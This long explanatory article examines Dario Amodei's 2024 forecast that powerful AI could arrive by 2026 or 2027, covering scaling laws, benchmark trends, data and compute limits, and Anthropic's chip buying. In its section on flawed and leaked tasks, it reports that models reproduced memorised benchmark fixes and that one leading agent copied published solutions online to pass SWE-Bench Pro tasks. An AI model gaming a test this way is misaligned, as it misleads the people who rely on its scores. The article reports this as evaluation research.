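# Dario Amodei's November 2024 reasoning that powerful AI could arrive by 2026 or 2027 (Lex Fridman Podcast #452)

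## What did Amodei forecast, and how firmly?

Dario Amodei is a co-founder and the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. In November 2024 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when AI would outdo the best human experts. Amodei answered that if AI kept improving at its recent rate, it would do so in 2026 or 2027. He called this method unscientific and thought a somewhat later date was more likely. His answer lasts less than three minutes, and much of it is qualification.

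Amodei came to AI from biophysics. The Hertz Foundation's short profile, *Dario Amodei* (2024), mentions a prize-winning doctoral thesis on neural circuits. He joined the Chinese company Baidu in late 2014 to work on speech recognition, and later worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *#452*, came out on November 11, 2024. It lasts more than five hours, and Amodei speaks for the first two hours and forty minutes, before two Anthropic colleagues take over. The times in the outline on the official episode page are about seven minutes later by that point than the times given here, which come from the podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* and match the video.

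### Scaling laws

At Baidu, Amodei noticed that speech models improved whenever his team made them larger, gave them more data or trained them for longer. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, turned a similar impression into measurements for text, with Amodei among the co-authors. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. For each model they recorded the loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text. The loss fell along a smooth curve as the parameters, the data or the computing power grew. For parameters the curve is

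L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and N_c a constant. The matching exponent is 0.095 for data and about 0.050 for computing power. Exponents this small mean dependable gains at a steep price: doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, and ten times the computing power lowers it by about 11%. The three also have to grow together. On the podcast Amodei compared them to the ingredients of a chemical reaction, which stops when one of them runs out. He added that follow-up work later in 2020, *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), showed the same pattern for images, video and mathematics.

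Nobody could derive these curves from first principles in 2024. Amodei told Fridman, in what he labelled pure speculation, that language might contain a long tail of ever rarer patterns and that a larger network captures more of them. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) have since offered a partial explanation, covering only the data curve, in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. Words far apart in a text are only weakly correlated, so a model needs more data to detect the connection. More data therefore lets it use more of the preceding text, which reduces its uncertainty about the next word. If correlations fade with distance at a rate β and uncertainty shrinks with context at a rate γ, the exponent for data should be γ/(2β). This prediction matched the results from small models that the team trained on two collections of text.

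A harder problem in forecasting ability is that the laws describe loss. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether lower loss would bring better performance on useful tasks, and later evidence is mixed. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the rest, performance jumped suddenly, fluctuated, declined or showed no trend. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites other 2025 evidence that loss does track capability as long as the training data stay the same, but developers change the data whenever they improve them. Nobody can therefore infer a level of expertise from a loss curve, and Amodei did not derive his dates from one, though none of this implies that overall ability stalls as models grow.

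### What counts as powerful AI

The thing Amodei was dating has a definition. He finds "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) an imprecise term with too much science fiction attached, and prefers "powerful AI", which Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024, defines by six properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, so that it can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch.
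- It has every interface open to a person working remotely, including text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet, and uses them with more skill than the most capable humans.
- It can take on a task lasting hours, days or weeks and finish it alone, asking for clarification when it needs to.
- It has no body, but can control existing robots, tools and laboratory equipment through a computer.
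- The hardware that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work independently or together, as human colleagues do.

Amodei summarizes powerful AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He repeated the definition in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, so what he is forecasting has not changed.

The target is demanding because all six properties must hold at once. A system that proves famous theorems but cannot run a two-week project unaided would not qualify. The requirement for millions of copies is partly a forecast about hardware. Amodei expected clusters, the large groups of linked chips that train and run models, to be big enough for this within two to three years, whether or not the models were good enough. Fridman's question set a slightly higher standard than the essay, because he asked about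 a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in "every" relevant discipline, while the essay says "most". Amodei did not comment on the difference. The essay's wording is the better standard, since he wrote it with care and later reused it.

At 2:02:36, a quarter of an hour before giving dates, Amodei argued that AGI is not a discrete thing. He imagined people in 1995 repeatedly announcing that "someday" there would be supercomputers. Computers got faster and came to do remarkable things, but a new kind of computing didn't begin on any particular day. He sees AI as a similarly smooth exponential. That makes it a little odd to name a year, and odder that the essay calls powerful AI "the threshold" at which a clock starts.

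The two positions are compatible up to a point, since smooth progress can still cross a threshold on a particular date, and the six properties serve as that threshold. But the properties have no common scale, and a model won't necessarily acquire them all in the same year, so Amodei's forecast is better thought of as dating a period of gradual progress.

### The argument and its hedges

The answer runs from 2:18:36 to 2:21:15. Amodei began by placing models at the level of a high school student in 2022 and an undergraduate in 2023, and said they were starting to reach that of a PhD holder by late 2024. These levels were his impressions, though elsewhere in the interview he pointed to test results in coding and science. Models were also gaining abilities they had lacked, such as operating a computer. If progress continued at that rate, they would surpass the best human experts in 2026 or 2027.

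Amodei expected the rate to continue because most of what he called blockers, meaning anything that might stop the rise, had already disappeared. He had seen many more of them in 2020 and had guessed then that the field would get through. His hunch was that the rest would disappear too. The argument also depends on there being no ceiling below human ability, which Amodei had called his "strong instinct" early in the interview (12:30).

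Amodei based the date on the school levels, and his confidence that something like it would come true on the blockers. He said that if you believe the straight-line extrapolation, you get 2026 or 2027, but that he did not fully believe it. He thought "some mild delay relative to that" was most likely.

Amodei's method gave 2026 or 2027, but his own best guess was later. He did not say how much later, and he gave no probabilities. A mild delay might suggest 2028 or so, but that is an interpretation. Every adjustment he made pushed the date back, so the two years are the early end of what he expected. In the essay, he likewise wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" and might take much longer. But ten minutes after the forecast, he pictured a century's progress happening "from 2027 to 2032 or something", so he cannot have given the delay much weight.

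The hedges qualify different things, and the podcast's producers kept only some of them in the clip that opens the episode.

| What the hedge qualifies | What Amodei said | In the opening clip? |
|---|---|---|
| His confidence | He was "not at all confident" | No |
| The method | It was "totally unscientific", a matter of eyeballing the rate | Only the eyeballing |
| The school levels | One can quibble about which tasks they apply to | Yes |
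| The course of events | A data shortage, limits on clusters or a disaster in Taiwan could derail it | No |
| The date | A "mild delay" was most likely | No |
| The far tail | In some possible worlds it does not happen in a hundred years | Yes |
| The scaling laws | They are "empirical regularities", not laws of the universe | No |

Some of these hedges are weaker than they sound. Right after the hundred-year remark, Amodei said that the number of such worlds was falling rapidly. He also said that he would bet on the scaling laws continuing. He described himself as "not at all confident", but he also said that the field was running out of compelling reasons why powerful AI would not come in the next few years. The most natural reading is that he was unsure of the exact year but fairly confident that it would come in the next few years. His hedge about the method deserves to be taken at face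 value, since much earlier in the interview (6:34) he had said that "nothing but inductive inference" showed that the next two years would resemble the last ten.

### How the caveats fell away

Amodei expected people to drop his caveats. Before giving the dates, he predicted that people would repeat "AI CEO said 2026" for two years and that whoever made the clips would crop out the sentence he had just spoken. When he gave figures for programming at about 2:31, he complained again about people on Twitter who strip out caveats.

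The podcast itself made the first cropped version, in the episode's opening minute. The clip begins with the school levels, reaches 2026 or 2027, and then cuts to the worlds where powerful AI doesn't arrive for a hundred years. It then adds a remark about running millions of copies, which Amodei had made well before the timeline question. The clip leaves out the outcome Amodei considered most likely, which falls between the near date and the hundred-year delay. The warning about clips comes more than two hours later in the episode.

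Other accounts strengthened the forecast further. The day after the release Averbook, a student who summarises podcasts, posted a thread that gave 2026–2027 for "superintelligent AI" and called this a conservative estimate, which implies that it could come sooner, whereas Amodei's hedges were that it could come later. The thread ends with a note that Claude wrote it. ForkLog's *Anthropic CEO Predicts Superintelligent AI Within Three Years* opened by saying that AI "will reach" human-level capabilities by 2026, and mentioned possible delays only afterwards.

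Anthropic and Amodei himself also stated the forecast more firmly, as outsiders did. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes a March 2025 submission to the US government in which Anthropic cited the essay for the statement that "we expect" powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. In a January 2025 passage that Glenn Lockwood reproduces on his website, Amodei called 2026–2027 "most likely". Neither statement includes the mild delay, so a reader who met the forecast through them would reasonably think it firmer than the one Fridman heard.

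### Arrival and effects

Amodei forecast the arrival of powerful AI separately from its wider effects, which he expected to take five to ten years. Powerful AI could therefore arrive on his schedule and most of the world could still look much the same for some years.

In the interview he placed that figure between two views he rejected. The first is that AI will build ever better AI until, within days, every possible invention exists. Amodei replied that hardware takes time to make, that experiments on complex systems are often more informative than any amount of modelling, and that an AI worth having must work within human laws. He associated the second view with the economist Tyler Cowen, who, as Amodei understood him, expects radical change to take 50 or 100 years because institutions absorb technology slowly. Amodei had more sympathy with this view, but he had repeatedly seen a few people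 inside one of Anthropic's customers or a government grasp what is coming, and fear of falling behind a competitor then help them persuade everyone else. He called his estimate an instinct and said he could easily see how it might be wrong.

The essay develops the idea most fully for biology. Amodei guessed that powerful AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. He did not guess a larger speedup because biological processes in cells and animals take time and many experiments have to be done in sequence. He estimated that even a drug that clearly works would need about a year for testing and approval.

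Any delay in the arrival of powerful AI would also delay its effects. Amodei wrote in October 2024 that the medical advances on his list, including the elimination of most cancer, might come "7-12 years from now", and he described the AI timeline behind that figure as aggressive. The figure combines about two years for powerful AI to arrive with the five-to-ten-year span for its effects. That puts the effects between roughly 2031 and 2036, before adding any mild delay.

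## How does the extrapolation reach 2026 or 2027, and is it sound?

Amodei's dates appear to come from extending his school levels, which rise by about one a year, from high school in 2022 to the edge of PhD level in late 2024. At that pace, models would be solidly at PhD level in 2025 and would overtake the best professionals a year or two later. Amodei didn't spell out this arithmetic, but it is the obvious way to get from his levels to his dates. His estimate of the pace of progress has held up well and, if anything, was too cautious. The last step of the extrapolation is the weakest, because nobody had measured how far above PhD level powerful AI would be.

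### The school levels

Amodei cited no test scores for the high school and undergraduate labels. For the PhD label, he pointed to coding and to graduate-level mathematics, physics and biology, and gave OpenAI's o1 as his example in those three subjects. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 two months before the interview came out. It was the first well-known reasoning model, which is a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

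The usual test of graduate-level science was GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), a set of multiple-choice questions that specialists wrote so that a web search would not reveal the answers. In *GPQA*, Rein and colleagues (2023) found that people who had or were pursuing a PhD in the question's subject got 65% right. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, though they had full use of the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average. Guessing gives 25%. GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, got 39%. In September 2024, OpenAI reported in *Learning to Reason with LLMs* that o1 got about 78% on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset, against about 70% for experts with PhDs it had recruited.

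The label "PhD level" therefore had a real basis. In about eighteen months, models had gone from scoring slightly above educated outsiders on a respected exam to scoring slightly above specialists. OpenAI sensibly cautioned that doing better on some problems a PhD holder should be able to solve did not make o1 more capable than a PhD holder in all respects.

Top scores on GPQA Diamond have since become too close to 100%, and to each other, to show which model is best at science. In April 2026 Anthropic reported 94.5% for its model Claude Mythos Preview, and listed Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 94.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 92.8%.

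### The SWE-bench forecast

Amodei's most concrete example was SWE-bench, which is also the easiest to check. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses 2,294 problems that programmers had already fixed in 12 popular Python projects. A model receives the code from before the fix and the original problem report, and has to change the code to fix the problem. Hidden tests then check that the change fixes the problem and breaks nothing else.

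Amodei put the best score at about 3% in January 2024 and 50% in October. He guessed it would reach at least 90% in another ten months, though earlier in the interview he had allowed about a year. He knew that a straight line could not hold for long, since a score stops at 100%, and he described progress as an "S-curve" that would soon flatten.

- **Straight line.** A rise of 47 points in ten months is 4.7 points a month. Starting from 50%, the line passes 90% after about 8.5 months and reaches 97% at ten. In the eleventh month it passes 100%, which is impossible.
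- **S-curve.** In a logistic curve the quantity that grows steadily is the log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the share of tasks solved. The log-odds are −3.48 at 3% and 0 at 50%, so they rise by about 0.35 a month. A score of 90% corresponds to 2.20, which the curve passes after about 6.3 months. At ten months it also reaches 97%, because the curve is symmetrical around 50%.

"At least 90%" was thus a little more cautious than either curve, but the real scores still came in lower.

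| Date | Straight line | S-curve | Leading published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 83% | 92% | 72.7% |
| August 2025 | 97% | 97% | 74.9% |
| November 2025 | over 100% | 99% | 80.9% |
| April 2026 | over 100% | nearly 100% | 93.9% |

The August and November scores come from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), and the May score from a compilation of Anthropic's results, Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues*. After November, progress almost stopped, and Anthropic's next model, in February 2026, gained half a point. The first published score above 90% seems to be the 93.9% that Anthropic reported for Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, when the other models it listed scored below 81%. That was more than seventeen months after the 50% score, so Amodei's guess was about half a year too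 early.

### Two versions of the test

Part of the error was in the starting figures, which do not come from the same version of the test. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) gives the earlier record on all 2,294 tasks as 3.8%, the closest match to Amodei's "3 or 4%". In that set-up, a search program picked files that looked relevant, and the model wrote its fix in one go, without running any code.

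The 50% figure refers to the 49% that Anthropic reported for the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI had published this 500-task subset only in August 2024, after programmers screened the original benchmark for vague descriptions and unfair tests. The model also worked as an agent that could run commands, look at the results and try again.

Both changes raise scores. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4o solved 16% of the original test and 33.2% of Verified. The scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and feeds back the results, can matter even more. On another subset, GPT-4 scored from 2.7% to 28.3%, depending on the scaffold. The 49% also depended on Anthropic's set-up. The same Claude model scores 38% on *SWE-bench Verified*, a leaderboard run by a Princeton team.

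A rough correction is to raise the 3.8% by the same log-odds that GPT-4o gained from the switch to Verified, which gives about 9%. An S-curve that rises from 9% to 49% in ten months needs another full ten months to reach 90%. This correction doesn't account for the scaffold. Tools were a real advance, because a model that can run its own code is more useful, but going from no tools to some tools happens only once, so the next ten months could not repeat that gain.

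### Flawed and leaked tasks

The other part of the error comes from the test. OpenAI audited 138 Verified tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. At least six engineers reviewed each task. In one task, the hidden tests import a function by a name the description never mentions, so a correct solution fails unless it happens to use that name.

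That makes about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the set. A model that solved all the other tasks but none of these would score about 84%. The near-standstill at 81% is therefore weak evidence that models had stopped improving.

It also makes 93.9% an odd score, since a model can reach it only by solving at least about 50 of the flawed tasks. Models may solve some of these by guessing what the tests check for, and they probably solve others from memory, because the projects and their fixes are public. OpenAI got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of particular tasks or fixes, so all three had seen some of them in training. For the ten best entries on the Verified leaderboard, *BenchChecker* (2026) estimates that removing the leaked tasks lowers scores by up to 11.8% of their value overall, and by more than 20% on tasks that would take a programmer one to four hours.

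Newer tests give better evidence. SWE-Bench Pro has longer tasks, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In log-odds that is about 0.32 a month, close to the pace in Amodei's example. OpenAI then found that roughly 30% of these tasks were broken as well. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired or retired 480 of the 731 tasks, because models had improved so much that faulty tasks caused much of their remaining failure. They also cut the agents off from the internet. In earlier runs a leading model had copied published solutions on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it solved only 237 of those when the team blocked the site hosting the solutions.

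Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks. Some memorised code may still help it, but the repaired and locked-down test leaves much less room for that. Amodei's underlying claim, that AI would soon solve almost any task of this kind, came true later than he guessed.

### Measuring the pace properly

A good guess about one benchmark does not justify the much longer extrapolation to powerful AI. School levels rank a PhD holder above an undergraduate but don't measure the distance between them, so a line drawn through the levels at "one level a year" has no fixed slope.

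The best reply is to build a scale that does have distances, and the research organisation Epoch AI has tried to do so. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines about 40 benchmarks by a method from educational testing, which estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every test together. Epoch AI also built a narrower index for mathematics, in which the probability that model i answers question j correctly is

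P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a_j(θ_i − b_j)))

where θ_i is the model's ability, b_j the question's difficulty and a_j how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If ability rises steadily, the score on any single question set of this kind follows an S-curve. It flattens near 100% while ability keeps rising. The formula also explains how a harder test can take over when an easier one fills up, as long as some models have taken both.

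The index shows that school levels were a poor measure of AI progress. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The record rose only from 126.2 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 126.5 for Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. Amodei's even yearly steps don't reflect that flat stretch, and they didn't predict the faster rise that followed. Since the first reasoning models in September 2024, the record has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. It stood at 162.5 in June 2026.

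Amodei assumed that the recent rate of progress would continue, but it roughly doubled at about the time he was speaking. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this finding by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and scoring each curve on how well it predicted later data not used to fit it. Progress had clearly sped up on three measures: the index, the mathematics index, and the length of the software tasks that AI can finish. The fourth, WeirdML, which gives models only five attempts at working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, but it has little data from before reasoning models.

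There is good evidence for the speed-up but not for its shape, because several curves fitted about equally well. Those curves diverge more the further ahead they are extended. Epoch AI tested predictions up to a year ahead, whereas Amodei was looking two or three years ahead.

Faster progress makes his dates more plausible, but it can't establish them. An arrival date depends on both how fast ability is rising and how far it has to rise, and no one has worked out what index score would count as powerful AI.

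### Beyond the PhD

The school levels have the same gap. There is no exam above the PhD, and Nobel Prizes are awarded for discoveries rather than exam scores. Amodei's answer was his instinct that AI won't stop improving before it reaches human level, which suggests that models will reach that level eventually but doesn't indicate when.

Problems with no known answer are a better guide to ability at that level than exams are. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, counts an OpenAI model's disproof of a central conjecture in geometry among the main new evidence of 2026 (Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*). Mathematics is a favourable case, though, because it needs no laboratory and a proof can be checked line by line.

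Researchers have also kept writing harder exams. For *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), Phan and colleagues collected 2,500 questions from experts in many subjects, and the best model at the time scored 8%. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported 74.2% for Fable 5.2, with tools. Tools can explain only a small part of that rise, judging by the roughly eight points they added for Mythos Preview. The first score was low partly by design, since Phan and colleagues had discarded questions that the leading models could already answer. Even so, rising from 8% to 74% in under two years is remarkably fast, and it shows that the 8% was not a sign that expert knowledge was far off.

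But Phan and colleagues had warned in advance that a high score would show expert performance on closed questions with checkable answers, and would not by itself show that a model could do research on its own. Powerful AI has to work alone for days or weeks, which exam questions don't test.

### Exams and jobs

Evidence from actual work suggests the difference is large. Claude Mythos Preview beat the human thresholds on nearly all of Anthropic's automated research tasks, yet Anthropic judged it was not close to being able to replace its researchers, particularly senior ones. Staff said it struggled to manage ambiguous week-long tasks and to verify its work. One of the 18 people surveyed thought it could already stand in for an entry-level researcher or engineer. In one session, a user twice asked the model to check the facts in a tutorial it had written and still found errors.

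Even newer models score low on realistic office work. In *DAYJOB*, a benchmark from Surge AI, which sells training data, agents go through client records and prepare tax work, covering issues the client may have missed. The best model passes 10.8% of attempts. A pass requires meeting 95% of the marking criteria, which is a high bar, but clients expect tax work to be right.

A defender of the extrapolation could fairly reply that scores on SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam also started about this low and then rose, so 10.8% is unlikely to last. But AI may well improve more slowly at this kind of work. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a computer can immediately check whether an attempt succeeded. Wiblin adds that companies have put more effort into coding than into any other skill, because it sells well and speeds up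 their own research. Amodei told Fridman that programming would change fastest because a model can run its code and see the result, which it cannot do in biology.

Amodei's best example came from the field where he had the most reason to expect unusually fast progress. Epoch AI similarly warns that the three of its measures that showed progress speeding up depend heavily on mathematics and programming. Progress in other fields is less even. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a complex board game that AI could not master, which suggests that models have trouble learning from experience.

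Uneven ability matters because powerful AI needs all six of its defining properties at once, rather than a good average. Its arrival date therefore depends on whichever property comes last, but the scores Amodei extrapolated came from the abilities that were improving fastest.

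## What could have stopped it, and what became of each obstacle?

None of the obstacles Amodei named in November 2024 had stopped AI progress by December 2026. Developers found ways to get more use out of human text and to generate text of their own, spending on chips grew roughly as he expected, and no disaster in Taiwan cut off the supply. But chips are scarce, and AI companies, including his own, now want to slow down on purpose, which is the newest threat to his dates and one he did not list.

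Amodei discussed obstacles twice on the Lex Fridman Podcast. Early in the interview (from 15:39), Fridman asked what might slow AI down, and Amodei went through the obstacles. Later, he named a few in passing while giving his dates.

### Data

Text is one of the three ingredients that have to grow together, so a shortage of it would make extra computing power less and less useful. Amodei thought a shortage was possible but said he would bet against it. He estimated that the internet contains hundreds of trillions of words, much of it repetitive or written to rank well in search engines, and thought AI might write more of it in future.

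*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard estimate of the supply, about 300 trillion tokens of usable public human text, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. A token is a piece of text averaging about 0.8 English words, so the central figure is about 240 trillion words, in line with Amodei's. The paper projected that developers would have used all of it by some point between 2026 and 2032. The date depends partly on "overtraining", which means training a small model on more text than is efficient because a small model costs less to run afterwards. With fivefold overtraining, the stock would run out by 2027, and Meta's Llama 3 70B had already reached tenfold.

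In 2022 the same project had predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It moved the date after other researchers showed that carefully filtered web pages can work better than books and papers, and that a model can learn from the same text several times. The revision fits Amodei's view that obstacles tend to be overcome, but such discoveries don't delay the shortage for long. According to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computing power spent on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, grows fourfold each year. *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report by Epoch AI, puts the growth of training datasets at 2.7 times a year. At that rate, finding ten times as much text postpones the shortage by 2.3 years.

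Researchers have found ways to get more out of a fixed supply of text. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) recounts that up to four passes over the same text are nearly as good as new text, after which the gains fade quickly. *Pre-training under infinite compute* limited its models to 200 million tokens without limiting computing power, training larger models and combining the predictions of several. An ordinary method would have needed about five times as much text to do as well. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) also trained models on copies of the text with random words hidden, which discourages memorising, and gained the equivalent of 1.3 times as much text. They also found that a shortage of text hurts large models more than small ones, which makes scaling up harder. These last two studies used at most 400 million tokens, roughly a millionth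 of the available stock, so their exact multiples may not hold for the biggest models.

Amodei's main answer was synthetic data. In *It's All Training* (2026), a team led from the French company PleIAs trained small models entirely on text that other models had generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. Their 600-million-parameter model was trained on a small fraction of the tokens used for Qwen3-0.6B, an open model of similar size, but came within 5 points of it on multiple-choice tests and within 1 point on open-ended ones. It did much worse on tests of broad knowledge. The method also relies on a leading model to write the examples that the generating models learn from. The paper therefore shows that a strong model can teach a weak one with relatively little training data, but not that synthetic data can improve the strongest models, which have no better model to learn from.

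Larger developers nonetheless use synthetic text extensively. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes generating more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for Trinity Large, a 400-billion-parameter model trained on 17 trillion tokens.

AlphaGo Zero, the example Amodei gave, is the best case for going beyond the teacher. This Google DeepMind program started with no ability at the board game Go and surpassed human players by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. This worked because the rules of Go determine who won, so every game gave the program a reliable result to learn from. Reasoning models apply the same idea to mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer. They need very little human material. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 learned to reason from tens of millions of human-written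 tokens, which it turned into trillions of its own.

Amodei's bet has proved right so far. Human-written text may still run out before 2030, but for reasoning models, good tasks with answers a computer can check are now scarcer.

### Compute

When Fridman asked about the cost of ever larger data centres, Amodei said most leading companies were then working at a scale of about $1 billion, give or take a factor of three. He expected a few billion in 2025 and perhaps more than $10 billion in 2026. He also expected ambitions to build $100 billion clusters by 2027, and he thought all of this would happen.

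Amodei started with the cost of models and ended with the cost of clusters, which is much higher. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the hardware behind a leading model cost billions of dollars, but that the computing used to train it cost hundreds of millions, because one training run uses up only part of the hardware's life. As a forecast of training costs, "a few billion" in 2025 was too high. Amodei's April 2024 projection of $5–10 billion by 2025–2026, which *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) cites, was probably too high as well.

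He more likely meant the purchase price of a cluster, which Epoch AI found had been growing by a factor of 1.9 a year. The table extends that trend from the $1–3 billion end of his 2024 range. It also shows growth by a factor of three a year, the rate Amodei gave for the whole industry in February 2026.

| Year | Amodei's forecast | Growing 1.9 times a year | Growing 3 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
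| 2024 | About $1 billion | $1–3 billion | $1–3 billion |
| 2025 | A few billion | $2–6 billion | $3–9 billion |
| 2026 | Perhaps above $10 billion | $4–11 billion | $9–27 billion |
| 2027 | Ambitions for $100 billion | $7–21 billion | $27–81 billion |

His figure for 2026 is plausible on both trends, but $100 billion in 2027 exceeds both. The faster rate comes from his interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (Dwarkesh Podcast). Amodei estimated there that the industry would build 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026, 30 to 40 in 2027 and perhaps 100 in 2028, and that each gigawatt costs $10–15 billion a year.

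One gigawatt costs $50–75 billion over five years, so $100 billion would pay for a cluster of 1.3 to 2 gigawatts over that period. That is only 3–7% of what Amodei expects the industry to build in 2027, but far more than the largest training runs of 2025 used. Epoch AI put those at just over a tenth of a gigawatt.

Industry totals are much larger, but they don't count as confirmation because they cover many clusters, including those that serve customers. Wiblin put AI investment by the biggest cloud companies at about $600 billion for 2026, which would be $100 billion each if split evenly among six companies.

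Companies have had less trouble raising money than getting chips. The price of a given amount of computing power had fallen by about 30% a year over the past decade. Yet by July 2026, Wiblin reports, the cost of renting a 2022 chip had risen 50% in about seven months, even though the world's computing capacity was tripling every year. The number of machines able to print such chips grows by only about 20% a year. Amodei made his forecast in dollars, so during a shortage a company can spend as much as he forecast and still have fewer chips than it planned.

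### Why Anthropic did not buy more

Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic was not buying as many chips as it could if powerful AI was so close. A system able to do everything a Nobel laureate does would be worth trillions of dollars, yet Anthropic was spending somewhat less than some of its competitors.

Amodei replied that a company has to commit to data centres a year or two before it uses them, so it must guess its revenue that far ahead. Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown tenfold each year and stood at about $10 billion at the start of 2026. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Anthropic could order $1 trillion of computing power a year to match, a commitment of $5 trillion over five years. But if revenue came to only $800 billion, he said, nothing could save the company. If revenue grew fivefold each year, it would reach $250 billion, a quarter of the annual bill.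 He was confident about the technology but much less sure how quickly customers would adopt it, so he bought enough computing power to do well in good outcomes without risking everything on the best one.

Patel still objected that a company that owned a country of geniuses would not have to wait for customers, because it could set the geniuses to work on new businesses or better AI. Amodei answered that returns diminish, because raising the share of chips devoted to research from 50% to 70% gives a model only 1.4 times as much computing power, which improves it slightly. He also pointed out that nobody could manufacture the $10 trillion of computing power Patel's argument required.

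He also gave another reason, that the geniuses might arrive in mid-2028 instead of mid-2027, which is a risk about the technology rather than customers. Patel suspected that Anthropic's purchases would suit someone who thought powerful AI was ten years away, and Amodei denied holding that view. The purchases are consistent with his denial, since caution is justified if being wrong by one year could bankrupt the company. They do show that he took a delay of about a year seriously enough to plan for it, as he had in 2024.

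So far, buying too little computing power would have been a worse mistake than buying too much. Wiblin puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at $47 billion by May 2026, well ahead of a tenfold yearly rise. Amodei had told Patel that when demand exceeds what a company planned for, customers take up more of its chips, leaving fewer for research.

### Algorithms

Amodei also said that models might stop improving as they grow, for reasons nobody understands, or might need a new architecture or training method to keep improving. He had seen no sign of either. He said progress had sometimes seemed to level off before, until researchers fixed a problem with numerical stability.

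Trinity Large is a recent example of that kind of repair. The model contains many sub-networks and sends each token to only a few of them. A balancing rule is supposed to spread the work evenly, but early runs became unstable. Sirovatka and colleagues suspected that the rule was part of the cause, because its corrections were a fixed size and so it could never settle. They made several changes, including switching to corrections that shrink as the imbalance shrinks, and the final run finished without any sudden jumps in loss.

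A more serious worry was that larger training runs at leading companies were bringing smaller gains than expected, as The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported within days of the interview. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* also argues that returns on pre-training were already declining. But the reports were compatible with the scaling laws continuing to hold. Those laws predict falling returns per dollar, since ten times the computing power lowers the loss by only about 11%.

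They were right, though, that larger pre-training runs alone would not have sustained the pace of progress. On Epoch AI's index, the top score among models without reasoning has risen less than half as fast since late 2024 as the top score among all models. Reinforcement learning made up the difference, so future progress depends largely on whether it can keep scaling.

Amodei told Patel that it scales in the same way as pre-training. Performance is log-linear in the amount of training:

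score ≈ a + b · log₁₀(C)

where C is the computing power spent on reinforcement learning and a and b are constants for the task. Each tenfold increase in C adds the same number of points, b. Other companies had published such results for mathematics contests, and he said Anthropic saw them on a wide variety of tasks. Patel pointed out that no public scaling law for reinforcement learning exists, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust. The formula also implies a slowdown eventually. Developers can raise C very quickly while reinforcement learning uses a small share of their chips, but once it uses a large share, C can grow only as fast as the supply of chips. At three times a year, a tenfold increase takes about two years.

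Patel also raised an objection from Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. If a model needs specially built exercises to learn to use a spreadsheet, it may lack the core ability that lets people learn on the job, and developers may be scaling the wrong thing. Amodei compared this to early language models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow set of literary texts and performed poorly on other kinds of writing, but GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and began to generalise. He expects reinforcement learning to generalise too as the exercises become more varied.

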